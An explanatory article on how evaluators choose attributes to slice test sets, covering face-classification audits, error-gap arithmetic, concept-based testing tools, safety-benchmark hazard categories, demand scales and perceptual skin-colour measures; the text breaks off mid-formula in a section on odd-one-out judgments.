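# Human Categories or Model Features: Choosing the Attributes That Slice a Model Evaluation

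## What is an evaluation slice, and why does the choice of attribute matter?

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its average score on a set of test inputs. An average can hide a kind of input on which the model does much worse, so evaluators also score slices of the test set separately. A slice is a group of test inputs that share an attribute, such as photos with snow in them or questions that require arithmetic. The choice of attribute matters because the same errors can look harmless when the test set is divided by one attribute and alarming when it is divided by another. Evaluators can take attributes from everyday words, from measurements of how people perceive things, or from a model's internals, and it is not at all obvious which of these will reveal the failures that matter.

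The best-known slices come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified photos of faces as "female" or "male". About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which is used in medicine, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the error rates in percent.

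| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's service had the highest overall accuracy, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Slicing by one attribute at a time understates the problem. With Face++, skin type made almost no difference among men, so nearly all of the gap between darker and lighter faces came from women. Image quality might have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check this, the South African portraits can be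 examined separately, since they were of comparable resolution and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. All of Microsoft's errors on that subset were on darker-skinned women.

These numbers are now out of date. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and by August 2018 the gap between Microsoft's worst and best groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four general-purpose models that accept images, sound and text. They identified gender correctly in 94% to 99% of face images, except for one model that scored 49% on one dataset.

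Gaps persist on the related task of deciding whether two photos show the same person, though the group that fares worst is no longer predictable. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) compared eight models on two benchmarks. White faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight models on one benchmark, while African faces had the highest in all eight on the other.

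### Axes, slicing functions and error gaps

An axis is an attribute along which evaluators divide inputs. It can be yes-or-no (snow or no snow) or graded (how much of the picture is snow). Write the axis as a function *a*(*x*) that gives each input *x* a value. A slicing function is a rule that turns those values into membership of a slice:

ψ(*x*) = 1 if *a*(*x*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise,

where *t* is a cut-off that the evaluator picks. The slice *S* contains every test input for which ψ(*x*) = 1. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *y* the correct one, the error rate on the slice is

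err(*S*) = (number of inputs in *S* with *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / (number of inputs in *S*).

The error gap is the difference between that rate and the rate on a comparison group *C*:

gap(*S*, *C*) = err(*S*) − err(*C*).

Evaluators have to state which group they compare a slice with, because practice varies. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for finding slices automatically, compares a slice with all the data outside it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) compares it with every image of the same class, including those in the slice. The headline gap in *Gender Shades*, 34.4 points, is between the groups on which IBM's system performed worst and best. Evaluators also have to choose the smallest gap they will count as a failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it at 10 points of accuracy for the models they trained.

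Suppose a stop-sign detector makes 100 errors on 1,000 photos. An evaluator first splits the photos by time of day. The 500 day photos and 500 night photos contain 50 errors each, so the error rate is 10% in both groups. The evaluator then splits the same photos by whether they show snow. The 100 snowy photos contain 60 of the errors, an error rate of 60%, compared with 4.4% for the other 900.

| Slice | Photos | Errors | Accuracy |
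|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 50 | 90% |
| Night | 500 | 50 | 90% |
| Snow | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| No snow | 900 | 40 | 95.6% |

The same model shows a gap when the photos are split by weather but not when they are split by time of day, because snowy photos can be equally common in day and night. If the day and night halves each have 50 snowy photos with 30 errors and 450 others with 20, both have 50 errors in 500 photos. An evaluator who had labels only for time of day would miss the model's weakness on snowy photos.

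An attribute can also overlap with the right one without matching it. Suppose the evaluator slices by "bad weather" and gets 300 photos, made up of all the snowy ones and 200 rainy ones on which the model does as well as it does in sunshine. The model makes about 69 errors on this slice, a rate of 23%, compared with 4.4% on the rest. The evaluator would notice the gap, but would think it a third of its real size and would blame the rain as well as the snow.

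The choice of comparison group also changes the figures. The snow slice has an error gap of 55.6 points against the other 900 photos but 50 points against the whole set, because the whole set includes the snowy photos. If a slice makes up a share *p* of the data, its gap against the whole is (1 − *p*) times its gap against the rest. The two gaps are nearly equal for a rare slice, but when a slice covers half the data, its gap against the whole is half its gap against the rest.

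A model can have a small error gap between groups and still perform badly for all of them. Ovis1.5, one of eight models that Öztürk and colleagues tested, had an error rate of 49% on one benchmark, which is close to guessing. It was wrong about half the time for each ethnic group, yet by a standard measure of inequality, its rate of false matches was the most even across those groups of all eight models. Error gaps should therefore be reported alongside the error rates themselves.

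### Four sources of axes

Most evaluators, including those who test language models, start from concepts that people have already named, such as snow or skin type. For example, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test questions by background condition, task type, the operation needed to solve them and the constraints on the output. Anyone can understand a result in these terms, which is a large advantage. But somebody must think of the concept beforehand and then label the data with it. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, gives the example of a car detector that does badly on vintage cars. A typical image collection has no label for vintage cars, so scoring the existing labels, however carefully, won't reveal the slice.

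Measurements of human perception are a second source of attributes. Researchers use them to replace a category with a graded quantity, either by fitting dimensions to many people's similarity judgments or by using a scale that matches human vision, as some colour scales do. Coarse categories lose detail, as *Gender Shades* illustrates. Buolamwini and Gebru estimated skin types from photographs, without the instrument and questionnaire that a careful assessment would use, and merged six types into two partly to absorb one-step errors. A split into lighter and darker also leaves out other ways skin varies, such as hue.

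Evaluators can instead take attributes from inside the model under test. Between input and output, a neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. An internal feature is a direction or a single unit in those activations that responds to some property of the input. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x* and *v* is a direction, the feature's value is *a*(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*), the sum of the products of matching entries. The evaluator can put a cut-off on this value, as with any other axis. Researchers find such directions in several ways, including with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Evaluators don't have to name the property first. For example, Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a real chest X-ray model that detects collapsed lungs from the drains doctors insert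 to treat them. Its activations probably carry information about drains whether or not any radiologist labelled them. But someone then has to work out what the feature responds to, which is difficult.

Many automatic methods use none of these and work in the embedding of another model. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents an input, so that inputs it treats as similar lie close together. Face recognition systems work this way: they turn each face into a list of fixed length and measure the distance between two lists. To make a slice, an evaluator can pick a point *c* in the embedding and take every input within some distance *r* of it:

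ψ(*x*) = 1 if the distance from *g*(*x*) to *c* is less than *r*, and 0 otherwise,

where *g*(*x*) is the embedding of *x*. The usual choice for photographs is CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text from the web and places a picture near the words that describe it.

Human captions shaped CLIP's embedding, but it is not a set of human concepts, because no person chose its boundaries and its dimensions have no names. It tends to separate images by the properties people mention in captions, so a property they rarely mention, such as slight blur or the make of the camera, may have little effect on it. The embedding also has faults of its own. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings learned from web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether a search that relies on them will be less likely to flag some underrepresented groups.

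CLIP's embedding is not part of the tested model either; a stop-sign detector, for example, never computes it. Two photos that are close together in CLIP's embedding may be far apart in the detector's activations, and the detector may fail on only one of them for a reason that CLIP does not represent. Slices based on CLIP's embedding show how the tested model's errors are distributed across another model's representation of the data. These slices can be very useful because that representation is good and available to anyone, but they provide evidence about the tested model only through its errors.

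### Finding, explaining and deciding

People use slices to find a failure, explain it, and decide what to do about it. Finding a failure requires the least from an attribute, because errors only have to cluster along it and the clustering has to hold up on new data. Slices are appealing for finding failures in language models because, as *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, single errors often represent a wider pattern.

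Skin type did this job well in *Gender Shades*, but that did not show that skin type caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested this question in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They assembled a close copy of the parliamentary photo set and ran the August 2018 version of IBM's service on it. Accuracy was 82.5% for darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% for everyone else. They then changed the brightness of the skin in the photos and left the rest of the face alone. If skin type caused the errors, lightening the skin should have corrected many of them. It corrected 5 of the 212 darker-skinned women's photos with one editing method and 9 with another. Darkening the skin of 296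 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with one method and two with the other.

Hair seemed a more likely cause, since 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women that Muthukumar and colleagues counted had short hair. But when they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, the gap remained. A further analysis pointed to lips, eyes and cheeks, including makeup. The skin experiment is strong evidence because it changes one thing and tests the same system that made the errors, although the more realistic editing method shifted the average score slightly. The work on hair and facial features used substitute classifiers, so it can only suggest why IBM's service made those errors.

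Sometimes one attribute both locates a model's errors and explains them, most clearly when researchers build the cause in on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties on photos they had selected so that people with ties mostly wore eyeglasses too. Among people without ties, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall but 51.9% of the time for those in glasses. Glasses explain that failure because the researchers created the link between glasses and ties. Evaluators of a finished model rarely have such knowledge. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes an automatic search on LongBench v2, a test of language models on long documents, that found a slice with 93% errors. The slice combined a comparatively short context, a high overlap between question and context, and a low density of entity phrases. The search shows that errors are common where all three conditions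 hold, but not that any one of them causes errors.

Different decisions place different requirements on the attribute used to slice an evaluation. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company whose detector misses stop signs in snow. The company can't act on a group of misread photos until somebody describes what they share. It can then collect more photos in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the description is wrong, the effort goes to waste and may even make the model worse on other inputs. Delaying the launch only requires that the model fail in snowy places, but collecting more photos will work only if the failures come from a shortage of snow photos rather than, say, a wet lens.

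The face audits show the same split. Muthukumar and colleagues had set out to build classifiers that ignore skin type, hoping to equalize accuracy without much more varied training data. Their experiment showed that the classifier already came close to ignoring skin type, so they recommended more varied data instead. Skin type was therefore the wrong attribute for guiding a repair, but it was a good one for an airport deciding whether to buy the service, since the buyer needs to know whom the system fails and can leave the reason to the vendor. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* is quicker to infer a repair from a slice, treating weak symbolic manipulation as a sign that a language model saw too few mathematical derivations in training. That may well be right, but it would need to be tested by retraining with more derivations, because the low score on the slice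 does not establish it.

An internal feature may follow the cause of an error more closely than skin type does, because it is part of the computation that produced the error. But it is harder to act on. A company cannot photograph more examples of whatever activates unit 1,204, and a regulator cannot write a rule about it, until somebody works out what the unit responds to and describes it in words.

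## How do evaluators test models on concepts that people have named?

A concept that people have named has a description, which an internal feature lacks. Concept-based testing uses named concepts to choose or group test inputs. Evaluators can write new inputs that exercise a concept or search existing data for inputs that match it. Either way, they need only the model's answers. Other methods link named concepts to the model's internals. Concept activation vectors represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations, fitted to labelled examples, and concept bottleneck models predict named concepts before giving a final answer. The main difficulties in testing are thinking of the right concepts and getting enough examples of each.

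### Writing tests for a concept

By 2020, language models matched people on several standard benchmarks but still made mistakes on simple sentences. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted a practice from software engineering, where programmers test the separate functions of a program. Their method, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, recognizing names and following the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and encourage testers to add others that suit their task. The columns are three types of test, and testers fill in the cells that make sense.

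A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. Testers usually produce the inputs by filling a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", from lists of words. A sentiment model should rate one result, "I didn't love the food", as negative. An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the rating more positive.

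Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so testers can run them on unlabelled text. A model fails an invariance test on an input if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. The table gives failure rates, in percent, for three commercial sentiment services in November 2019.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with plainly positive or negative words | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
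| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | Minimum functionality | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Replace one place name with another | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional expectation | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

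These rates describe old systems, but another result from the same work still matters for slicing data. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT, a research model trained on film reviews. On the film-review benchmark, BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with some form of negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests that put the negation at the end, as in the sentence about the plane. An evaluator who sliced the benchmark by "contains negation" would have found little wrong. Negation was the right concept to test, but the benchmark presumably contained few of the hard cases.

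All three commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing such easy tests can't show that a system is fair.

In a study of whether the grid helps testers, 18 people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. One group worked without guidance, another received the list of capabilities, and a third received the list and the template tools. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests. The figures are averages per person.

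| | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list alone. Templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, which is much less than the variation between participants. These numbers are rough because each group had only six people. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a second person's separate ratings gave nearly the same totals.

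The list helped experts too. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many customer-reported bugs. In about five hours, the team wrote some 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. One of the new tests used hashtags that run words together, such as "#IHateYou".

Filling in the grid by hand is slow. In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate that writing five to seven templates takes an hour, and a full set takes between half a day and two days. Their tool uses language models to write the templates and checks the expected answers by a vote among several models. This saves a great deal of labour, but the vote could miss a mistake that the models share.

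### Widening the list of concepts

CheckList's rows concern language in general, so someone testing a toxicity filter can't use them to decide which kinds of toxicity to try. On their own, testers tend to search near the failures they have already found. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Weaver to help them search more widely. Weaver uses a language model to write a knowledge base, a network of concepts and the relations between them, and recommends concepts from it.

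The tester starts with a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver prompts the language model with questions based on 25 relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. One prompt is "List some types of online toxicity", and others ask about motives, places or means. The answers include "spreading misinformation", which is a means. Weaver then puts the same questions about the answers, which soon yields more concepts than anyone wants to read, so it shows ten at first. It looks for a set *G* of concepts with a high value of

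score(*G*) = (total distance between the concepts in *G*) + α × (total relevance of the concepts in *G*).

Weaver computes the distance between two concepts from their embeddings. To score a concept's relevance, it uses a small language model to rate how natural the sentence "{concept} often occurs in the context of {seed}" is. The constant α sets the balance between variety and relevance. Checking every possible set would take too long, so Weaver starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one that contributes least. Testers can open any concept to see more specific ones, ask for further suggestions or add their own.

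Across four tasks, Weaver's knowledge bases contained 91% of the concepts on reference lists, and 81% of their sampled links were valid. The reference lists for two tasks came from earlier research. For the other two, Yang and colleagues pooled the concepts that 20 participants had named without Weaver. High coverage of these lists shows that the language model rarely misses concepts people think of, but it can't show whether the model also supplies failures no tester thought of, because nobody has a list of those.

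The same 20 participants, all graduate students, tested how well ChatGPT could identify the stance of a text on feminism or climate change. Each spent half an hour with Weaver and half an hour without it. With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more clusters of related ideas. But they found about 11 failing tests with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions people without Weaver would run out of ideas and fall behind. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show it. The study is evidence that Weaver broadens people's search, but not that it helps them find more failures.

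Weaver also skews which topics people explore. In the feminism task, participants who used it looked at violence much more often but rarely explored science and engineering, a topic that came up readily without it. A team could guard against this by writing down its own concepts before seeing Weaver's suggestions.

Two practitioners who tried Weaver on their own products found new problems. One was using a language model to turn transcripts into instructions, and discovered that the model always kept the steps in transcript order, even when the speaker had made a detour and the steps needed rearranging. The other was building a tool to explain code, and found Weaver's first suggestions too generic. They became useful once the practitioner used the seed "specific challenges that novice programmers might have in comprehending data visualization code", which stated the product's goal more explicitly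 than the practitioner ever had.

### Finding every example of a concept

Written tests can show that a model fails on a concept, but not how often it fails on the inputs it receives in use. To measure that, evaluators need to slice real data, which usually has no label for the concept. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where people share evaluation results. Nearly all the slices used existing labels or properties that a short program could compute, such as text length.

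One example is a toxicity classifier that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer instead to Saudi Arabia or Turkey's ruling party. Adding more words finds more but still misses some. A search for "location" found 6% of the hotel reviews that discuss location. A longer list, which Yang and colleagues wrote after reading nearly a third of those reviews, found 65%.

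Their tool, SemSlicer, has a language model read every example instead:

1. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion in words, such as "Muslim".
2. SemSlicer turns the criterion into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?" A language model, a person or both can improve the wording.
3. It picks eight texts from the dataset to serve as worked examples. To make them varied, it can group the texts by their embeddings and take one from each group.
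4. A strong model, GPT-4 Turbo in the tests, answers the question for those eight texts. If nearly all the answers are the same, SemSlicer can have a model write extra examples of the rarer kind.
5. A smaller and cheaper model, Flan-T5-XXL, receives the question and the worked examples and answers yes or no for every text in the dataset.

The smaller model's answers thus serve as the slicing function. Yang and colleagues compared the results with 26 known slices from four datasets. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong in the slice) and recall (the share of the slice that the tool selects):

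F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best automatic version averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person helped to write the question averaged 75.9%. The automatic version scored 97% on reviews of books but only 30% on comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice but crowdworkers had not, and judged that 24 did belong, such as comments that mention scripture in the slice about Christians.

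Finding one slice in 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $1.70 when fully automated, and at most $9.56 with a person's help. Using crowdworkers would cost an estimated $432. At the lower prices, a team can afford to check dozens of suspected problems, which matters more in practice than a few points of F1.

Even inaccurate slices were good at revealing weaknesses. The tested models did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 true slices. SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven and raised one false alarm, but they distorted how much worse the models did on some slices. In one dataset, a toxicity classifier was right about 93.5% of all comments and 82.8% of those about gay people, a gap of 10.7 points. SemSlicer's version of that slice had an F1 score of only 41%, and the classifier was right about 87.8% of it, which cuts the gap to 5.7 points. Inputs that don't belong in the slice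 dilute the errors, as they do when an evaluator slices by "bad weather" and the model fails only in snow.

An evaluator also needs a reasonably complete slice to test a hypothesis. Suppose the toxicity classifier gets 8% of all comments wrong, and ten of its errors are on comments about Muslims. If the data contains 20 such comments, the error rate on them is 50%, and the suspicion that the classifier does worse on them is right. If it contains 200, the rate is 5%, and the classifier does better on them than on other comments. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the errors alone, and also has to find the comments about Muslims that the classifier got right. Yang and colleagues, citing Johnson and colleagues, warn of a related problem with automatic searches for weak slices. A model may do badly on the examples that a search returns but not on all examples of the concept they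 seem to share.

Evaluators can also collect a complete slice of the wrong concept. A researcher studying how well language models agree with different groups of people asked SemSlicer for texts about gender, but many of the results only contained words like "she". The researcher realized they were actually interested in power imbalances, and SemSlicer produced three new slices on that theme in seven minutes. The researcher agreed that most of the examples belonged in these slices. On texts about power and age, the models' agreement with people over 40 dropped sharply, a pattern that had not been visible in the whole dataset.

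### Hazard categories in a safety benchmark

Safety benchmarks also slice by named concepts, usually kinds of harm. AILuminate, a current test for chatbots run by the non-profit MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Four concern crime and abuse: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are weapons that kill indiscriminately, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, violations of intellectual property, sexual content and specialized advice. Ghosh and colleagues group the 12 categories into physical, nonphysical and context-dependent hazards.

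The prompts are written to provoke bad answers in these categories, so the slices exist before any chatbot responds. Version 1.0 has more than 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Several specialized language models check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share. Each chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent overall and for each hazard. A company planning a health service can therefore check the grade for specialized advice as well as the overall grade. But that category also covers elections, finance and law, so its grade is an average that could hide a weakness in health.

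In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates that a system's risk is no higher than that of a reference set of available models. The grade compares a chatbot with other chatbots, whereas an ordinary error gap compares a model's answers in one category with its own answers elsewhere. A chatbot could therefore earn a good grade on a hazard that all the chatbots handle badly. MLCommons also warns that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and the errors of the automatic judges, and that the prompts did not come from real users.

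An MLCommons working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but Ghosh and colleagues report that most members were researchers and engineers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists academics from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, representatives of civil society, and staff of Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Some of these companies build the kind of chatbots that the benchmark grades. Their agreement makes the categories more likely to become a common standard, but it also limits the list to what this group could agree to test. AILuminate has since grown into a family of benchmarks with 59,624 prompts, including tests in French and Chinese and tests of deliberate attacks. It still uses 12 categories, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

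### Grading how much a question demands

A category like "logical reasoning" puts easy and hard questions together, so a model's score on it depends on how many of each it contains. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace such categories with 18 scales that grade what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer questions at one level as at the level below. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, university and graduate study.

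GPT-4o graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. For each scale, it received a written description of the levels with three examples per level, and it reasoned step by step before choosing a number. Five of the researchers also graded 900 items and settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's grades and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

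To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues look at questions where no other demand is higher. If *d*ᵢ(*x*) is the level of question *x* on scale *i*, the slice for level *ℓ* is

*S*(*i*, *ℓ*) = all questions *x* with *d*ᵢ(*x*) = *ℓ* and *d*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ *ℓ* on every other scale *j*.

They plot a model's accuracy on these slices against the level and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave its ability score about the same.

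Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the grades predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple classifier that used the question's 18 levels and the chance of guessing wrong to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use no human-written scales. One received the average of the question's GloVe word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. The other was an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

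The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
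| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predict only as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but better on benchmarks that the predictor has never seen. On those new benchmarks, their probabilities also miss the true success rate by less, about 4 percentage points on average compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The advantage is smallest for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, where the demand levels scored 0.71 on new benchmarks and the fine-tuned model scored 0.70. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the data has too few very hard questions, a shortage that matters more for today's much stronger models.

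These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the latest version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The summary in Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number looks like the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

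The results are good evidence that concepts written by people can carry over to new material. They are weaker evidence that such concepts beat embeddings in general, because averaged word vectors are a crude embedding that ignores word order. The demand levels also came from GPT-4o, which interprets text far better than either of the methods they were compared with, so part of their lead may come from GPT-4o and not from the scales. A fairer test would compare the demand levels with an embedding from a model as strong as GPT-4o.

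The results also don't show which demand makes a model fail, although Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. Some demands tend to rise together in the data. Questions that require abstraction, for instance, usually require several other kinds of thinking too. To separate the effects of these demands, researchers would have to edit questions so that only one demand changes, much as Muthukumar and colleagues changed only the brightness of skin.

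The scales also leave a gap for safety, because all 18 concern whether a model can do a task. They don't predict whether it will deceive a user or help with a crime when it is able to. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to write scales for such tendencies, which would need test questions that reveal what a model is inclined to do.

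## Can measurements of human perception replace category labels?

Zhou and colleagues' scales replace a category with a grade, but someone had to choose what to grade and describe every level. Measurements of human perception can supply grades without these descriptions. They can also show how much distortion people tolerate in a picture, so engineers can require machines to tolerate as much.

### Measuring skin colour in two dimensions

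*Gender Shades* sorted faces into lighter and darker skin, but skin also varies from red to yellow. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured both properties directly from photos. They used CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision that describes each colour with three numbers. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second number, a\*, runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The hue angle combines the last two:

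h\* = arctan(b\* / a\*).

For skin, a\* and b\* are normally positive, so the angle lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Skin with a\* = 12 and b\* = 20, for example, has a hue angle of 59°. Thong and colleagues used cut-offs from earlier research on skin, counting skin as light if L\* was above 60 and as yellow if h\* was above 55°. The table shows the percentage of the 30,000 photos in CelebAMask-HQ, a common set of face images, that fall into each group.

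| | Red hue | Yellow hue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 46.95 | 27.48 | 74.43 |
| Dark skin | 19.28 | 6.29 | 25.57 |
| Total | 66.23 | 33.77 | 100 |

Only 6.29% of the photos show skin that is both dark and yellow. A test set of 1,000 photos with the same mix would contain about 63 of them, too few to measure a small error gap. Checking skin tone alone would not reveal this shortage, because a quarter of the photos show dark skin, enough for a slice. The share of dark, yellow skin was even lower, 4.68%, in a second dataset of 70,000 photos, and two image generators trained on that dataset reproduced its skew.

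Thong and colleagues then looked for biases in models, including Twitter's cropping tool, which picked the part of a large picture to show in a preview. They gave the tool 22,500 pictures, each with two faces from a pool of 739, and rated every face by how often the tool kept it, much as chess players are rated from wins and losses. The average ratings implied a 60.7% chance that the tool would keep a light-skinned face over a dark-skinned one, and a 58.3% chance that it would keep a red-hued face over a yellow-hued one. Hue mattered almost as much as tone, so an audit by tone alone would have missed the hue bias.

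The results for face verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person, are much less clear. All three systems tested were slightly more accurate on red-hued faces, by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. ArcFace had its highest accuracy (96.8%) on faces that were both dark and yellow-hued, while Dlib had its lowest (92.7%) on the same faces. These percentages are consistent with a group of 124 photo pairs, in which case the two systems differed by only five correct answers.

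The third test, like Muthukumar and colleagues' experiment, changed the skin and tried to keep everything else the same. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the skin in each CelebAMask-HQ photo lighter, darker, redder or yellower, and ran commercial services on the edited photos. Lighter skin made the services more likely to classify a man as a woman. Amazon's accuracy on men, for example, fell from 94.8% to 90.7%. Changes in hue had little effect. Hue mattered more for detecting smiles. Microsoft's accuracy on people who were not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8% when their skin was made redder, but only to 76.4% when it was made lighter.

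The generator sometimes also changed the background or the direction of the eyes. Thong and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing each edited photo with an unedited copy that had passed through the same generator. But if redder faces in the generator's training photos also smiled more, the edit may still have added a slight smile along with the redness.

These measurements remove the annotator's judgment of skin type, but some arbitrary choices remain. They describe skin as it appears in a photo, which depends on the lighting. The cut-offs also turn two continuous scales into four categories. An evaluator could avoid this by plotting the error rate against L\* and h\*, which would show whether the error rate changes gradually or jumps.

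### Finding dimensions with the odd-one-out task

Somebody still had to think of hue before measuring it. The odd-one-out task avoids that step. Participants see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two, without saying why. Changing the third picture can bring out different attributes. Two men of different ages may seem alike when the third picture shows a woman, but not when it shows another man who is as old as one of them.

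Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, collected 638,180 of these judgments on 4,921 faces. The 1,645 annotators had instructions to ignore pose, expression, lighting and accessories. Andrews and colleagues then trained a neural network to represent each face as a list of numbers, none of them negative, from which they could predict the judgments. Write *w*ᵢ(*d*) for the value of face *i* on dimension *d*, and *m*ₐ(*d*) for the weight, between 0 and 1, that annotator *a* places on that dimension. An annotator's weights together form a mask. The similarity of two faces for that annotator is

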